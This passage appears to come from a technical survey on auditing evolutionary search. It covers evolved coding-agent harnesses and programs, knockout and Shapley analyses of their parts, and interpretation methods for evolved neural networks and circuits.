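*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) organises a run by the model's written explanations of its edits. The interface converts each edit's description and reasoning into a list of numbers, so that programs with similar explanations appear close together. Users can switch to a view that arranges programs by their code. The cases where the two views differ are probably the most interesting for an audit. If two edits have nearly the same explanation but very different code, at least one explanation may be incomplete.

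The main view is a circular tree, with the seeds near the centre and later generations further out. Selecting a program highlights its lineage. By default, the interface flags any program that scores at least 15% above its parent. A language model can explain the code or compare two programs.

Twelve people tried EvoMaestro and ShinkaEvolve's existing web interface, each on a run of about 50 programs. They looked for promising programs, described the main strategies and tried to find programs that exploited weaknesses in the evaluator. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for understanding was 6 with EvoMaestro and 5 with the other interface. Median reported workload was 3.08 with EvoMaestro and 4.25 with the other interface. But the measures were the participants' own ratings and comments, so the study can't show whether their explanations of the runs were more accurate. Three participants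 had also helped with the earlier design interviews.

Liang and colleagues warn that the generated descriptions may be plausible but wrong, so a clear display could make users more confident in a false account. In a longer demonstration, one of the co-authors avoided this risk by checking the measurements. He wondered whether the best programs were using the full 50 seconds allowed, and found that none of those he examined ran for more than 20. He then told the model to keep searching until just before the limit, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500.

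The longer search was therefore a trait that a person had requested, which is another reason to log prompts.

### Traits that come from the base model

A language model tends to write code in particular ways. Van Stein and colleagues plotted programs by different models, found that they occupied different regions, and described these differences as coding "fingerprints". If a champion and many of its rivals share a feature, selection may have favoured it, or the model may just tend to write code that way.

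In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied how a language model mutates programs without selection. They asked the model to mutate a small program, accepted every valid result and repeated this 300 times. The programs used a simple language for moving an agent around a grid. To measure structural variety, they ignored details such as whether the agent turned left or right and compared only the remaining skeletons.

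A chain visited about 143 different skeletons with random mutation, but a median of about 10 with a language model, and many of the language model chains ended up alternating between a few programs. The model produced an average of 140 skeletons when the prompt asked for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when it asked for "a small mutation". The number also varied by model, from as few as one skeleton in 300 steps for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning.

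An auditor could use the same procedure as a control. If a feature becomes common even when every mutation survives, its frequency in a real run is poor evidence that the feature gives an advantage. However, the result comes from a very small programming language, and the comparison between models had only one chain for each model and prompt. Gurkan and colleagues also leave open how selection would change the outcome.

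In a coding agent, a language model writes the edits, and a frozen model also runs the finished harness. A champion might always run the tests before submitting a patch, although the harness contains no instruction to do so. The edit log won't show where this behaviour originated, because it came from the model's weights. Even the minimal seed in *HarnessCompass* doesn't solve this, because the model inside it already has all its learned behaviours.

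Those habits also affect which edits survive. *Self-Harness* (2026) found that the retained edits were specific to the model and the tasks, and tended to address the main failures under the initial harness. An edit telling a model to check its work will bring no gain if the model already does so, and may never enter the lineage, but it could be the most important edit in a run with a different model.

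One way to look for such traits is to swap the model while keeping the harness fixed. The auditor should run the seed harness too, because the champion's harness alone leaves two explanations open. The table gives invented results for an agent that runs the tests before submitting, as a percentage of tasks:

| Harness | Model | Habit of the original model | Supplied by the harness | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
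| Seed | Original | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Champion | Original | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Seed | Substitute | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Champion | Substitute | 10 | 80 | 10 |

If the auditor tested only the champion's harness, they could not tell a habit of the model from a behaviour that needs both the model and that harness, because in both cases the figure falls from 80 to 10 after the model swap. Testing the seed harness with the original model distinguishes the two, since only a habit of the model would also appear there.

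Yang and colleagues carried out a swap of this kind with their self-modifying agents, though they measured success and not particular behaviours. Each search produced two harnesses, which they tested on 120 software repair tasks:

| Model running the tasks | Seed harness | Harnesses from the GPT search | Harnesses from the DeepSeek search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 77.5%, 75.0% | 79.2%, 76.7% |
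| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7% | 83.3%, 85.0% | 86.7%, 86.7% |

All four harnesses did better than the seed when run on the other model family, so their benefits don't seem to depend entirely on the original family. But the gains were two to five tasks out of 120, and each percentage has a standard error of three to four points. Changing the model while keeping the seed harness made a difference of 6.7 points, more than any evolved harness did.

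In these searches, one model wrote the edits and another ran the tasks. Swapping the model that runs the tasks tests where a behaviour comes from when the agent is working. To test whether an edit reflects the tendencies of the model that wrote it, the auditor has to send the prompt that produced the edit to another model and compare the proposals. EvoReplay supports this second test, which is the only one that applies to an ordinary evolved program, because the finished program contains no language model.

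A swap can mislead the auditor in two ways. A substitute may fail because it can't use the harness's tool format, which would make a harness trait look like a habit of the original model. Models trained on similar code may also share a habit, which would then look like a harness trait. The auditor should therefore try several substitutes from different developers, after confirming that each can complete simple tasks with the harness.

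## Removing evolved parts to see what they do

Swapping the model inside a coding agent replaces a very large part of it. Most audits need the same kind of test for smaller parts, such as a paragraph of the prompt, a tool, or one instruction in a digital organism's genome. The result of this test, called a knockout or ablation, depends on where the auditor draws the part's boundaries, what replaces it, and which agent it is removed from.

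### Choosing the part and its replacement

A part should be something that works, or stops working, as a unit. In Avida it can be a single instruction, as in the EQU knockouts. In a coding agent, a file is often the wrong unit. *Beneath the Surface*, by Wang and colleagues, includes the largest study discussed in this section. They found configuration files that held both tool settings and advice on solving tasks, and separated the two setting by setting. In another agent, some code wrote reminders suited to the current task, and a slot in the prompt template displayed them. Removing either would have made the other useless, so they treated them as one part.

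The auditor then has to decide what fills the gap, because each replacement tests something different:

| Replacement | Example | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Delete a paragraph of the prompt | The effect of the part, plus any damage to what surrounds it |
| Inert filler | Put in an instruction that does nothing | The effect of the part while its place stays occupied |
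| The ancestor's version | Restore the parent's code | The effect of the mutation |
| Misdirected content | Supply a reading meant for another unit | Whether the agent uses the information |

In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) knocked out instructions in multicellular digital organisms by replacing them with inert filler. Each filler instruction drew exactly as many random numbers as the instruction it replaced. Otherwise, each knockout would also have changed every later chance event in the simulation, and the comparison would have mixed the effect of removing the instruction with the effect of chance.

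The team tested sensors and messages by misdirecting their content. They swapped sensor readings between the processors inside a cell, and returned messages to their sender instead of blocking them. They didn't switch sensors off because a cell may come to rely on a sensor being on at a certain frequency without using the information it carries, and switching the sensor off would harm that cell too. An auditor could do the same with a coding agent's memory by giving it notes from an unrelated task. If the agent does as well with the wrong notes as with its own, it isn't using the content of its notes, even if deleting the notes file makes it crash.

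Every version then needs repeated tests. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, the champion beat the seed by 18 points on the first pass through the benchmark (74.2% of tasks solved against 56.2%), but by 4.4 points over eight passes. Comparing an agent with itself is the simplest way to find out how much variation to expect. Moreno and colleagues ran 20 competitions between identical copies of the original organism, and counted a knockout as significant only if its result fell outside the central 98% of the range predicted from these controls. About one harmless knockout in a hundred will still look harmful by this standard, so they reduced their final counts to allow for this.

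After removing parts one at a time, the auditor removes them in pairs, since one part may compensate for the loss of another. Finally, the auditor adds each part by itself to an ancestor that lacked it.

### Removing from the champion and adding to the seed

Removal from the champion shows whether the finished agent still depends on a part, given everything else it has. Addition to the seed shows whether the part helps an agent that has none of the other changes. The answers differ whenever parts affect each other. If $S_0$ is the seed's score, $S_A$ and $S_B$ are its scores with one part added, and $S_{AB}$ is its score with both, the interaction is

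$$I = (S_{AB} - S_0) - \big[(S_A - S_0) + (S_B - S_0)\big].$$

The interaction between A and B is zero if their separate gains add up, negative if the parts together achieve less than the sum of those gains, and positive if they achieve more. When A and B are the only differences between seed and champion, the champion without B is the same agent as the seed with A, so four agents are enough for both tests.

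Neither test shows what a part did when it first appeared. To learn this about the output cutter in the invented run, an auditor would have to remove it from D or add it alone to D's parent, B.

### Parts of evolved coding agents

Wang and colleagues ran each of the 16 combinations of four evolution methods, two harnesses and two benchmarks once, for 20 generations. The methods were AHE, described in *Agentic Harness Engineering*; HyperAgents, which can also edit its own search procedure; A-Evolve, which admits a child only if it outscores its parent; and GEPA. The harnesses were Codex and MiniSWE, and evolution could change the inner source code only in MiniSWE. The benchmarks were τ³-Banking, which has 97 bank customer-service tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2, which has 89 command-line tasks. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4.

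The team tested every seed and champion eight times on every task. Reliability is the average success rate over all attempts, and coverage is the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once. Reliability rose in 11 of the 16 cases and coverage in 10. Every champion solved some tasks that its seed had never solved, but also failed every attempt at some tasks that its seed had solved at least once. The HyperAgents champion with MiniSWE on banking gained 13 tasks and lost 10, while its reliability rose by 5.2 points.

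Some of this turnover is probably chance. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If two identical agents each made eight attempts, almost half the time only one of them would solve the task. A second set of eight passes with the seed would show how many tasks an unchanged agent appears to gain and lose. Wang and colleagues did compare the first four passes with the last four, and found that some overall changes on the banking benchmark went in opposite directions in the two halves.

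Large changes on single tasks are harder to attribute to chance, especially when the traces show a cause. On a database recovery task, the Codex seed failed all eight times and GEPA's champion succeeded seven times. In the traces the team compared, the seed lost the original log of recent changes while inspecting it, whereas the champion saved a copy first. On a banking task, AHE's champion with Codex fell from five successes to none. It ended the conversation after opening a checking account, although the customer had also asked for a savings account and funding. These changes were among the largest in their lineages, so they are not typical.

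To find out which changes produced the gains, the team took eight champions, picked two groups of changes from each, A and B, and added each group alone to the matching seed. The table gives reliability in percent:

| Benchmark | Harness | Method | Seed | Seed + A | Seed + B | Champion | Interaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | MiniSWE | AHE | 27.4 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 0.0 (−4.5 to 4.9) |
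| Banking | MiniSWE | HyperAgents | 27.4 | 34.4 | 32.0 | 32.6 | −6.3 (−11.7 to −1.2) |
| Banking | Codex | AHE | 30.3 | 29.6 | 34.8 | 36.2 | +2.1 (−2.2 to 6.2) |
| Banking | Codex | HyperAgents | 30.3 | 37.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 | −6.6 (−12.6 to −0.6) |
| Terminal | MiniSWE | AHE | 65.9 | 67.7 | 69.1 | 70.2 | |
| Terminal | MiniSWE | GEPA | 65.9 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 68.5 | |
| Terminal | Codex | AHE | 69.9 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 72.1 | |
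| Terminal | Codex | HyperAgents | 69.9 | 69.1 | 68.0 | 72.6 | |

In the HyperAgents case with MiniSWE on banking, A changes how the agent reaches the bank's systems. The seed agent types shell commands, while A gives the agent structured tools with named arguments. B changes only the task prompt, which now includes instructions to take one action at a time, reread the customer's latest message and base advice on documented policy.

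Added to the seed, A raises reliability by 7.0 points and B by 4.6. If these gains added up, the champion would score 39.0, but it scores 32.6. The rounded scores give an interaction of

$$32.6 - 34.4 - 32.0 + 27.4 = -6.4,$$

and the published value of −6.3 comes from unrounded ones. Taking A out of the champion would cost only 0.6 points, and taking B out would raise the score by 1.8. An auditor who ran only these knockouts might conclude that neither part matters, though the champion is 5.2 points better than a seed with neither.

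According to the study's appendix, A and B together reproduce this champion, so no third change is missing from the calculation. But the champion's version of B refers to tools that A supplies, so the team had to rewrite B for shell commands to test it alone. They also gave the agent with only A neutral instructions, because the seed's prompt refers to a shell that this agent no longer had. The two test agents are therefore not exact subsets of the champion, and the rewriting may account for some of the −6.4.

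The differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. The standard deviation of reliability across passes was 3.1 points for the seed and 4.1 for the champion, so their eight-pass averages have standard errors of about 1.2 and 1.5 points. The 1.8-point difference between the champion and the seed with A could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that B harms the champion. The interaction has a wide interval because it combines the errors of four scores. That interval excludes zero, but by a rough calculation neither HyperAgents interaction would stay significant after correction for the four interactions the team tested.

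The HyperAgents case with Codex on Terminal-Bench 2 seems to show the opposite. A is a new set of instructions about checking work, and B installs software that the tests may need. Each alone scores below the seed, yet the champion scores 2.7 points above it:

$$72.6 - 69.1 - 68.0 + 69.9 = +5.4.$$

The +5.4 may include the effect of changes that belong to neither A nor B, so it doesn't establish that the instructions and the software only work together. The appendix describes the parts in the Terminal-Bench 2 cases as targeted subsets, which need not include all of the champion's changes, and the team published no interactions for them. The +5.4 also has a standard error of about 2.4 points if the two lower-scoring agents vary about as much as the seed and the champion. The missing test is the seed with only A and B added. This agent should score about 67.2 if the effects of A and B simply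 add up, so a score near that would point to the champion's other changes, while a score near 72.6 would mean that A and B help each other.

The study also tested whether any extra advice would help by giving each seed a generic reminder, such as to check the available tools and verify the result. Fifteen of the 16 parts scored higher than the matching reminder. But on Terminal-Bench 2 with Codex, the reminder lowered reliability from 69.9% to 65.7%. The two HyperAgents parts scored 69.1% and 68.0% there, which was higher than the reminder but still below the untouched seed. An auditor should therefore compare each part with the seed as well as with the reminder.

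### Dividing a gain among the parts

In the banking case, A is worth 7.0 points if the auditor adds it to the seed and 0.6 if the auditor removes it from the champion. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, combines such figures into one contribution for each part. The auditor considers every order in which the parts could join the seed, notes how much each part adds when its turn comes, and takes the average. For part $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ parts,

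$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the gain over the seed of an agent that has only the parts in $S$. Two parts can join in two orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 7.0 | −1.8 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| Average | 3.8 | 1.4 |

The averages add up to 5.2, the champion's total gain. With two parts, the difference between the averages always equals the difference between the scores with each part alone, here 34.4 − 32.0 = 2.4. That difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so the ranking of A above B is uncertain too.

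Losses from single knockouts don't add up in this way. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, studied how well yeast survives ultraviolet light when it lacks one or more of five repair genes. They approximated the result by

$$\tilde F = e\,(0.26d + 0.17c + 0.12a + 0.20cd + 0.15ad + 0.10ac),$$

where each letter is 1 if that gene works and 0 if it doesn't. The fifth gene contributed so little that it dropped out. Removing $e$ alone eliminates all of the function, removing $d$ eliminates 61%, $c$ 47% and $a$ 37%, which makes 245% in total. The single knockouts count the same function several times, because most terms need two or three genes at once. The Shapley value divides each term equally among its genes, which gives 42.5% for $e$, 24.7% for $d$, 18.5% for $c$ and 14.3% for $a$.

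The exact calculation needs a score for each of the $2^n$ combinations of $n$ parts, so ten parts require testing 1,024 agents. Wang and colleagues spent about 600 dollars on eight passes through the banking benchmark for the MiniSWE seed. At that rate, a full analysis of ten parts would cost more than 600,000 dollars. Kaufman and colleagues measured some of the combinations and trained a statistical model to predict the rest. For eight pairs of nerve cells in a worm, they had data on 31 of the 256 combinations, and the model explained between 65% and 80% of the variation in tests on combinations left out of its training data. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2006), in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, developed versions of the analysis for larger systems and applied them to evolved neural networks of up to 100 elements that control agents searching for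 food.

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which the parts could be added. The lineage acquired them in only one order, and some of the combinations in the average would never have survived in the run. A's 3.8 points therefore measure its contribution to the finished agent, not how much it added when it appeared.

### Parts whose removal seems to do nothing

In the HyperAgents case with Codex on banking, removing A from the champion would lower reliability from 36.9% to 36.5%, and removing B would raise it to 37.2%. Removing both would lower it to 30.3%. Testing only single removals would therefore make both parts look useless, although together they account for the whole gain. This is probably because A adds advice on banking procedures to the text of the task and B puts similar advice in a separate skill file, so the agent still has much of it after losing either one.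 Kaufman and colleagues likewise interpret a negative interaction as a sign of overlap or redundancy.

An auditor can also miss a part's effect because it is tiny. Suppose a harness has 20 rules that are each worth 0.3 points, or 6 points in all, and reliability varies from pass to pass with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. To detect the loss of one rule at twice its standard error, the auditor would need about 850 passes of each version. If the auditor removed ten rules together, about nine passes of each would be enough.

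*Methods to Estimate Cryptic Sequence Complexity* (Moreno, 2024) proposes three ways to estimate the number of "cryptic" sites, which contribute to fitness but don't show up in single knockouts.

To measure effects too small to detect individually, the auditor removes random groups of sites that seemed harmless when removed individually, and records how often groups of each size cause a detectable loss. A few sites with fairly large effects produce losses at different group sizes than many sites with small effects, so fitting a curve to the results estimates both the number of sites and their average effect. Moreno tested this on an artificial genome of 1,000 sites, 50 of which had small effects that averaged 0.35 of the smallest detectable loss. The method estimated 30 sites with an average effect of 0.5. Both estimates are inaccurate, but their product, the total effect, is 15, compared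 with a true value of 17.5.

To find redundant sites, the auditor removes sites from the genome one at a time until any further removal causes a detectable loss. Repeating this many times produces a set of minimal "skeletons". If five sites can do the same job, each skeleton keeps only one of them. Each of these sites is missing from most skeletons, but removing it from a skeleton that kept it does serious damage. A site with a tiny effect is also often missing, but removing it from a skeleton does little damage. With 20 skeletons of a 4,000-site genome, the method identified 80 of the 94 redundant sites.

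Comparing skeletons also gives an estimate of the total number of useful sites. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how often they recapture the same individuals, and Moreno applies the same calculation to sites that recur across skeletons. In a genome of 10,000 sites, five skeletons contained 504 different sites between them. The estimate was 558 useful sites (95% interval 533 to 583), and the true number was 555.

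In these tests, Moreno set the effect of every site himself and left out random variation in the fitness measurements. With a noisy evaluator, some harmful removals will look harmless by luck, and these mistakes add up in the skeleton. Rarely used parts cause a similar problem. Moreno and colleagues removed instructions from their multicellular organisms as long as the simulation gave exactly the same results for 2,048 time steps. Twenty-one of the stripped organisms later proved significantly less fit than the originals. The team suspects that the test was too short, or its grid too small, for some instructions to come into use. In a coding agent, a rule for recovering from a full disk would probably look useless for the same reason. The auditor should therefore compare the fully stripped agent with the original in a longer test, even if each removal looked harmless on its own.

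### Parts that matter without a visible connection

An auditor who saves work by skipping parts that nothing else seems to use can miss parts that the system needs, and would have done so in a well-known hardware experiment. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. The circuit used a corner of 10 by 10 cells and had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any outside components. The evaluator measured every candidate on the real chip, and after about 4,100 generations the best circuit distinguished the tones without visible errors.

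Thompson first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output, which ruled out about half of the circuit. He then had a program pick a cell at random, fix its output at 0 or 1 and measure the circuit's performance again. If performance was unchanged, the cell stayed fixed, and the program picked another.

Thirty-two cells remained that Thompson couldn't hold at a constant value without making the circuit worse. Some had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these constant degraded the circuit severely, although none of its neighbours used its value as an input. Thompson suggested that the cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The evaluator had scored only the output voltage, so evolution could use any physical effect that changed it.

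Thompson's search also missed some small effects. Fixing certain cells in one corner lowered the score by too little to measure, even though these tests were longer than those used during evolution, but the loss was noticeable once all of those cells were fixed. He then checked such cells by hand, watching the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch rare errors.

The wiring diagram accurately recorded the configuration but left out some ways the cells affected each other. A coding agent can have unrecorded connections too. Even if no code loads a notes file, the model may find it when listing the folder and follow what it says. An auditor should therefore base the list of parts on everything the agent can reach, and use the diagram of known connections only to decide what to test first.

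### Damage that misidentifies a part's function

Even a large, repeatable effect can mislead researchers about what a part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers fully understand, the processor of an early Atari games console. In an exact simulation of the chip, they removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start.

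The chip has 3,510 transistors. Removing any one of 1,565 made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. The transistors whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong belong to general circuits, such as the ones that add numbers, which that game happened to need to start and the others didn't. Someone who didn't know the chip might mistake them for "Donkey Kong transistors", but removing them might well stop a fourth game that has nothing in common with Donkey Kong.

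The same mistake is easy to make with a benchmark. Suppose removing one function from a coding agent makes it fail every database task and nothing else. The function may only convert date formats, and the database tasks may be the only ones that need the conversion. If the auditor records the function as the agent's database skill, people may expect its removal to make the agent safe around databases, but the agent would still work with any database that stores dates differently.

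As a remedy, Jonas and Kording suggest isolating one operation by having the processor repeat the same arithmetic at every step, so that a failure would show which transistors that operation needs. For the coding agent, the auditor can call the function directly with dates, file names and error messages and see which of them it changes. The auditor can then distinguish between the two explanations by running the agent without the function on tasks that contain dates but no database, and on database tasks without dates.

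## Interpreting evolved neural networks

An auditor can test a function in a coding agent's code by calling it directly, but a unit in an evolved neural network outputs only a number, whose effect depends on the rest of the network. Some search methods at least label each connection to show the order in which it arose, and researchers have developed several ways to find out what the units do.

### Connections with dates

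Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, introduced NEAT, a method that evolves a network's wiring together with its weights. Every network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs and no hidden units in between. Two kinds of mutation make it larger:

- *Add connection* links two unconnected units and gives the link a random weight.
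- *Add node* splits an existing connection. It disables the old connection and puts a new unit in its place, with an incoming connection of weight 1 and an outgoing connection that has the old weight.

NEAT gives each new connection an innovation number, which is the next value of a counter shared by the whole population. Descendants inherit the number along with the connection, and NEAT uses these numbers to line up two parents' genomes for crossover. An auditor can use the numbers in the champion's genome to tell roughly when each of its connections first appeared, even if nobody kept a log.

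A hypothetical robot has two obstacle sensors and one steering output. It turns right when the output's total is positive and left when it is negative. Its neural network includes a hidden unit, H.

| Innovation number | Connection | Weight | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left sensor → steering | 0.8 | disabled |
| 2 | right sensor → steering | −0.5 | enabled |
| 3 | left sensor → H | 1.0 | enabled |
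| 4 | H → steering | 0.8 | enabled |
| 9 | right sensor → H | −1.4 | enabled |

Connections 1 and 2 were in the first network, so the order of those two numbers means nothing. A mutation then split connection 1, adding H and connections 3 and 4 in a single step. A later mutation linked the right sensor to H. Numbers 5 to 8 went to connections that this network didn't inherit. The auditor needs a list that matches numbers to generations to tell when each mutation happened.

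The numbers also don't show what a connection does. In Stanley and Miikkulainen's experiments, a unit with total input $x$ outputs $1/(1+e^{-4.9x})$. If both sensors read 1, H outputs 0.12 and the steering total is −0.40, so the robot turns left. Without connection 9, H outputs 0.99, the total is +0.29 and the robot turns right. Connection 9 determines which way the robot turns when there are obstacles on both sides. But weights keep changing after a connection appears, and the genome doesn't record when. If connection 9 started with a weight of −0.2, the total was then +0.28 and the robot still turned right, so the connection would have taken on its present role only after its weight changed.

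*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, which also describes NEAT, explains that complex strategies elaborate on simpler ones, so the search is likely to preserve existing abilities. An auditor might therefore reasonably start by guessing that the oldest connections produce the basic behaviour and later ones refine it, though each part still needs testing.

A high or low number doesn't indicate how useful a connection is either. New structure often lowers fitness at first. In the example, splitting connection 1 would have made the robot turn right with nothing in view, because H outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. NEAT protects new structure by dividing the population into species whose members compete mainly with each other, so a connection can last for some generations without being useful. One of Stanley and Miikkulainen's own tests casts doubt on their claim that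 the additions that survive are "always justified". The task was XOR (the output should be 1 only if exactly one of two inputs is 1), which needs only one hidden unit. NEAT succeeded in all 100 runs, but its solutions averaged 2.35 hidden units, and only 22 had just one. The extra units may have helped earlier in the run, or they may have survived only because the networks containing them were fit for other reasons.

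Matching numbers don't always mean shared ancestry. If the same connection arises independently in two networks in one generation, both copies get the same number, but if it arises again in a later generation, it gets a new number. Crossover complicates the record further because a child's connections may come from different branches of the phylogeny.

In one run, Stanley and Miikkulainen linked a jump in fitness to a new connection. The networks had to balance two poles on a moving cart. In generation 21, a mutation connected the sensor for the long pole's angle to a hidden unit that had previously received only the cart's position. The network could then combine the two readings, and its fitness rose sharply. The new connection completed this ability, much as the pivotal mutation completed EQU in Avida, but the older hidden unit was just as necessary.

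### Silencing units

Lesion analysis, which knocks out a network's units or connections, is well suited to controllers like those in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001) evolved agents for simple foraging and navigation tasks, using fully recurrent networks, in which every unit could feed into every other. In experiments with the same task but different sensors, they found a common structure in which one "command neuron" switched the network between radically different modes of behaviour. When the agents could sense their position, this neuron responded to their location and orientation, like a map of the environment. The switch could also rely on memory, as the study's title indicates.

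Silencing a command neuron should leave the agent stuck in one mode, and holding the neuron on should keep the agent in another. Both results would be the same whether position or memory normally controls the switch. To distinguish the two, the auditor has to record the neuron as the agent moves around, then place the agent at the same spot after different recent histories. If the neuron's activity depends on the history, memory is involved.

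Single lesions can also miss redundant units, which is why the Shapley analyses of evolved controllers silence units in combination.

### Studying the agent and its surroundings together

A controller's output changes what its sensors will read next, so part of the explanation for its behaviour may lie outside the network. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses one such case in detail. The agent moves left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Seven rays measure the distance to the object. The network has seven sensory units, five interneurons that all feed each other, and two motor units. Evolution set the weights and other constants, but the wiring was fixed. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used for selection and 97.08% on 10,000 random trials.

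The state $s_i$ of each unit changes over time according to

$$\tau_i \frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(s_j+\theta_j)\big) + I_i,$$

where $\tau_i$ determines how slowly the unit responds, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$, $g_j$ and $\theta_j$ are constants of unit $j$, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The sensory input $I_i$ depends on where the object is relative to the agent, which depends on how the motor units have moved the agent so far. Beer therefore analysed the 14 units and the object's two coordinates as a single system with 16 variables.

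Beer started with the agent's behaviour. The agent first centres an object and then scans back and forth across it. The swings get smaller if the object is a circle, but the agent eventually moves away from a diamond. He tested shapes with only some of a diamond's corners and found that the agent responds mainly to width. It catches objects up to about 33 units wide and avoids wider ones, with some exceptions. The circles in training were 30 units wide and the diamonds 42.4.

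Next, Beer calculated what the agent would do if an object stayed still at each place in its field of view. This gave a map with three main kinds of zone. The agent would move towards the object in some zones, move away in others, and stop in a central zone. He then plotted the paths of falling objects on the map. Because the units respond with a delay, the agent overshoots the centre each time, which produces the scanning. It finally comes to rest in the stopping zone when the object is a circle, but a diamond produces a larger avoidance zone that turns the agent away before it can settle.

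This explained why the agent wrongly caught some objects nearly as wide as a diamond. Each path crosses the centre line several times, and as objects get wider, the stopping zone shifts until it traps the agent at an earlier crossing. Two earlier crossings remained, so Beer predicted that the agent would also wrongly catch objects in two ranges of width beyond that of the diamond. Tests confirmed both, one from about 47.7 to 54.5 and the other starting at about 59. The evaluator had used only circles and diamonds, so more trials with those shapes could not have exposed these errors. A correct prediction about untested inputs is much better evidence for a mechanism than an explanation that fits known behaviour.

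Beer also swapped the circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments of the fall. The agent repeatedly gained and lost its commitment to catching or avoiding the object until late in the trial. This agent therefore has no moment of decision, and no unit that makes the decision, for an auditor to find.

Beer also lesioned interneuron 10, which lowered the score for avoiding diamonds only from 99.38% to 99.18%, but the score for catching circles from 95.08% to 88.77%. He considered these drops small enough to leave the unit out of the rest of his analysis. But the shortfall from a perfect score on circles more than doubled, so an account without interneuron 10 leaves out part of how the agent catches them.

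Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called the analysis "a tour de force of detailed dynamical modeling". It took a great deal of work for one agent with 14 units, and the same maps would be much harder to draw for a controller with hundreds of units and a camera.

### Measuring what a network stores

Instead of following every unit over time, an auditor can ask how much information the units hold about the world. A network that copies its sensors holds some, but only what the sensors already provide. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, count only the information that goes beyond the current sensor readings:

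$$R = H(E:M\,|\,S) = H_{\text{corr}} - I(S:E) - I(S:M).$$

$E$ is the state of the environment, $M$ the network's internal state and $S$ the state of its sensors. $H_{\text{corr}}$ is the total correlation among all three, and $I$ is the information that two of them share. $R$ is measured in bits.

If the sensor readings leave an object equally likely to be moving left or right, a unit that always registers the true direction has an $R$ of 1 bit. A unit that is right three quarters of the time has 0.19 bits, and one that only copies a sensor has 0 bits.

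Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on a variant of Beer's task. Blocks drift diagonally as they fall, and the agent must catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. The agent has four sensors with a blind gap in the middle. Only three of the eight sensor patterns identify a block's size, so remembering earlier readings should help. The team evolved both conventional neural networks and networks of Markov gates. They described the world with four binary features: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the left or right, whether it is small or large, and which way it is moving. They could then calculate $R$ for each feature separately, and for a single unit as well as the whole network.

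$R$ increased as the agents evolved and was correlated with fitness. The agents also built up representations during their lifetimes, as they observed and responded to the blocks.

The team acknowledge that the four features reflect their own view of what matters, so a low $R$ could mean that the network tracks something else. Looking at one unit at a time can also mislead, because two units can jointly store a feature that neither stores alone. For example, if two units agree whenever the block moves left and differ whenever it moves right, the auditor may learn nothing about direction from either unit by itself.

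A high $R$ also doesn't prove that the agent uses the information. If a unit registers the block's direction but has no influence on the motors, $R$ is 1 bit, yet lesioning the unit doesn't change the agent's behavior. The auditor can use $R$ to choose which units to test, then feed those units the wrong direction and see whether the agent goes the wrong way.

### The same picture from evolution and from training

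The methods above can show how one network works, but not whether evolved networks are easier to interpret than networks produced in other ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture but come from two different sources.

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images, selected one or more as parents, and received a new set of mutated offspring. Visitors could publish an image for others to continue from. A variant of NEAT evolved the network behind each image. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour. Because the only inputs are positions, researchers can also draw any hidden unit's output as an image that shows the unit's entire behaviour.

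Kumar and colleagues took three evolved networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and trained a network to reproduce each image by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. SGD failed in all three attempts to reproduce the skull with the original evolved wiring, so they rearranged each evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers and types of unit, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps on every pixel of the image. The resulting pictures looked identical to the originals.

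In the evolved skull network, the hidden units show left-right symmetry from the early layers onward, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network's hidden units show a mix of irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

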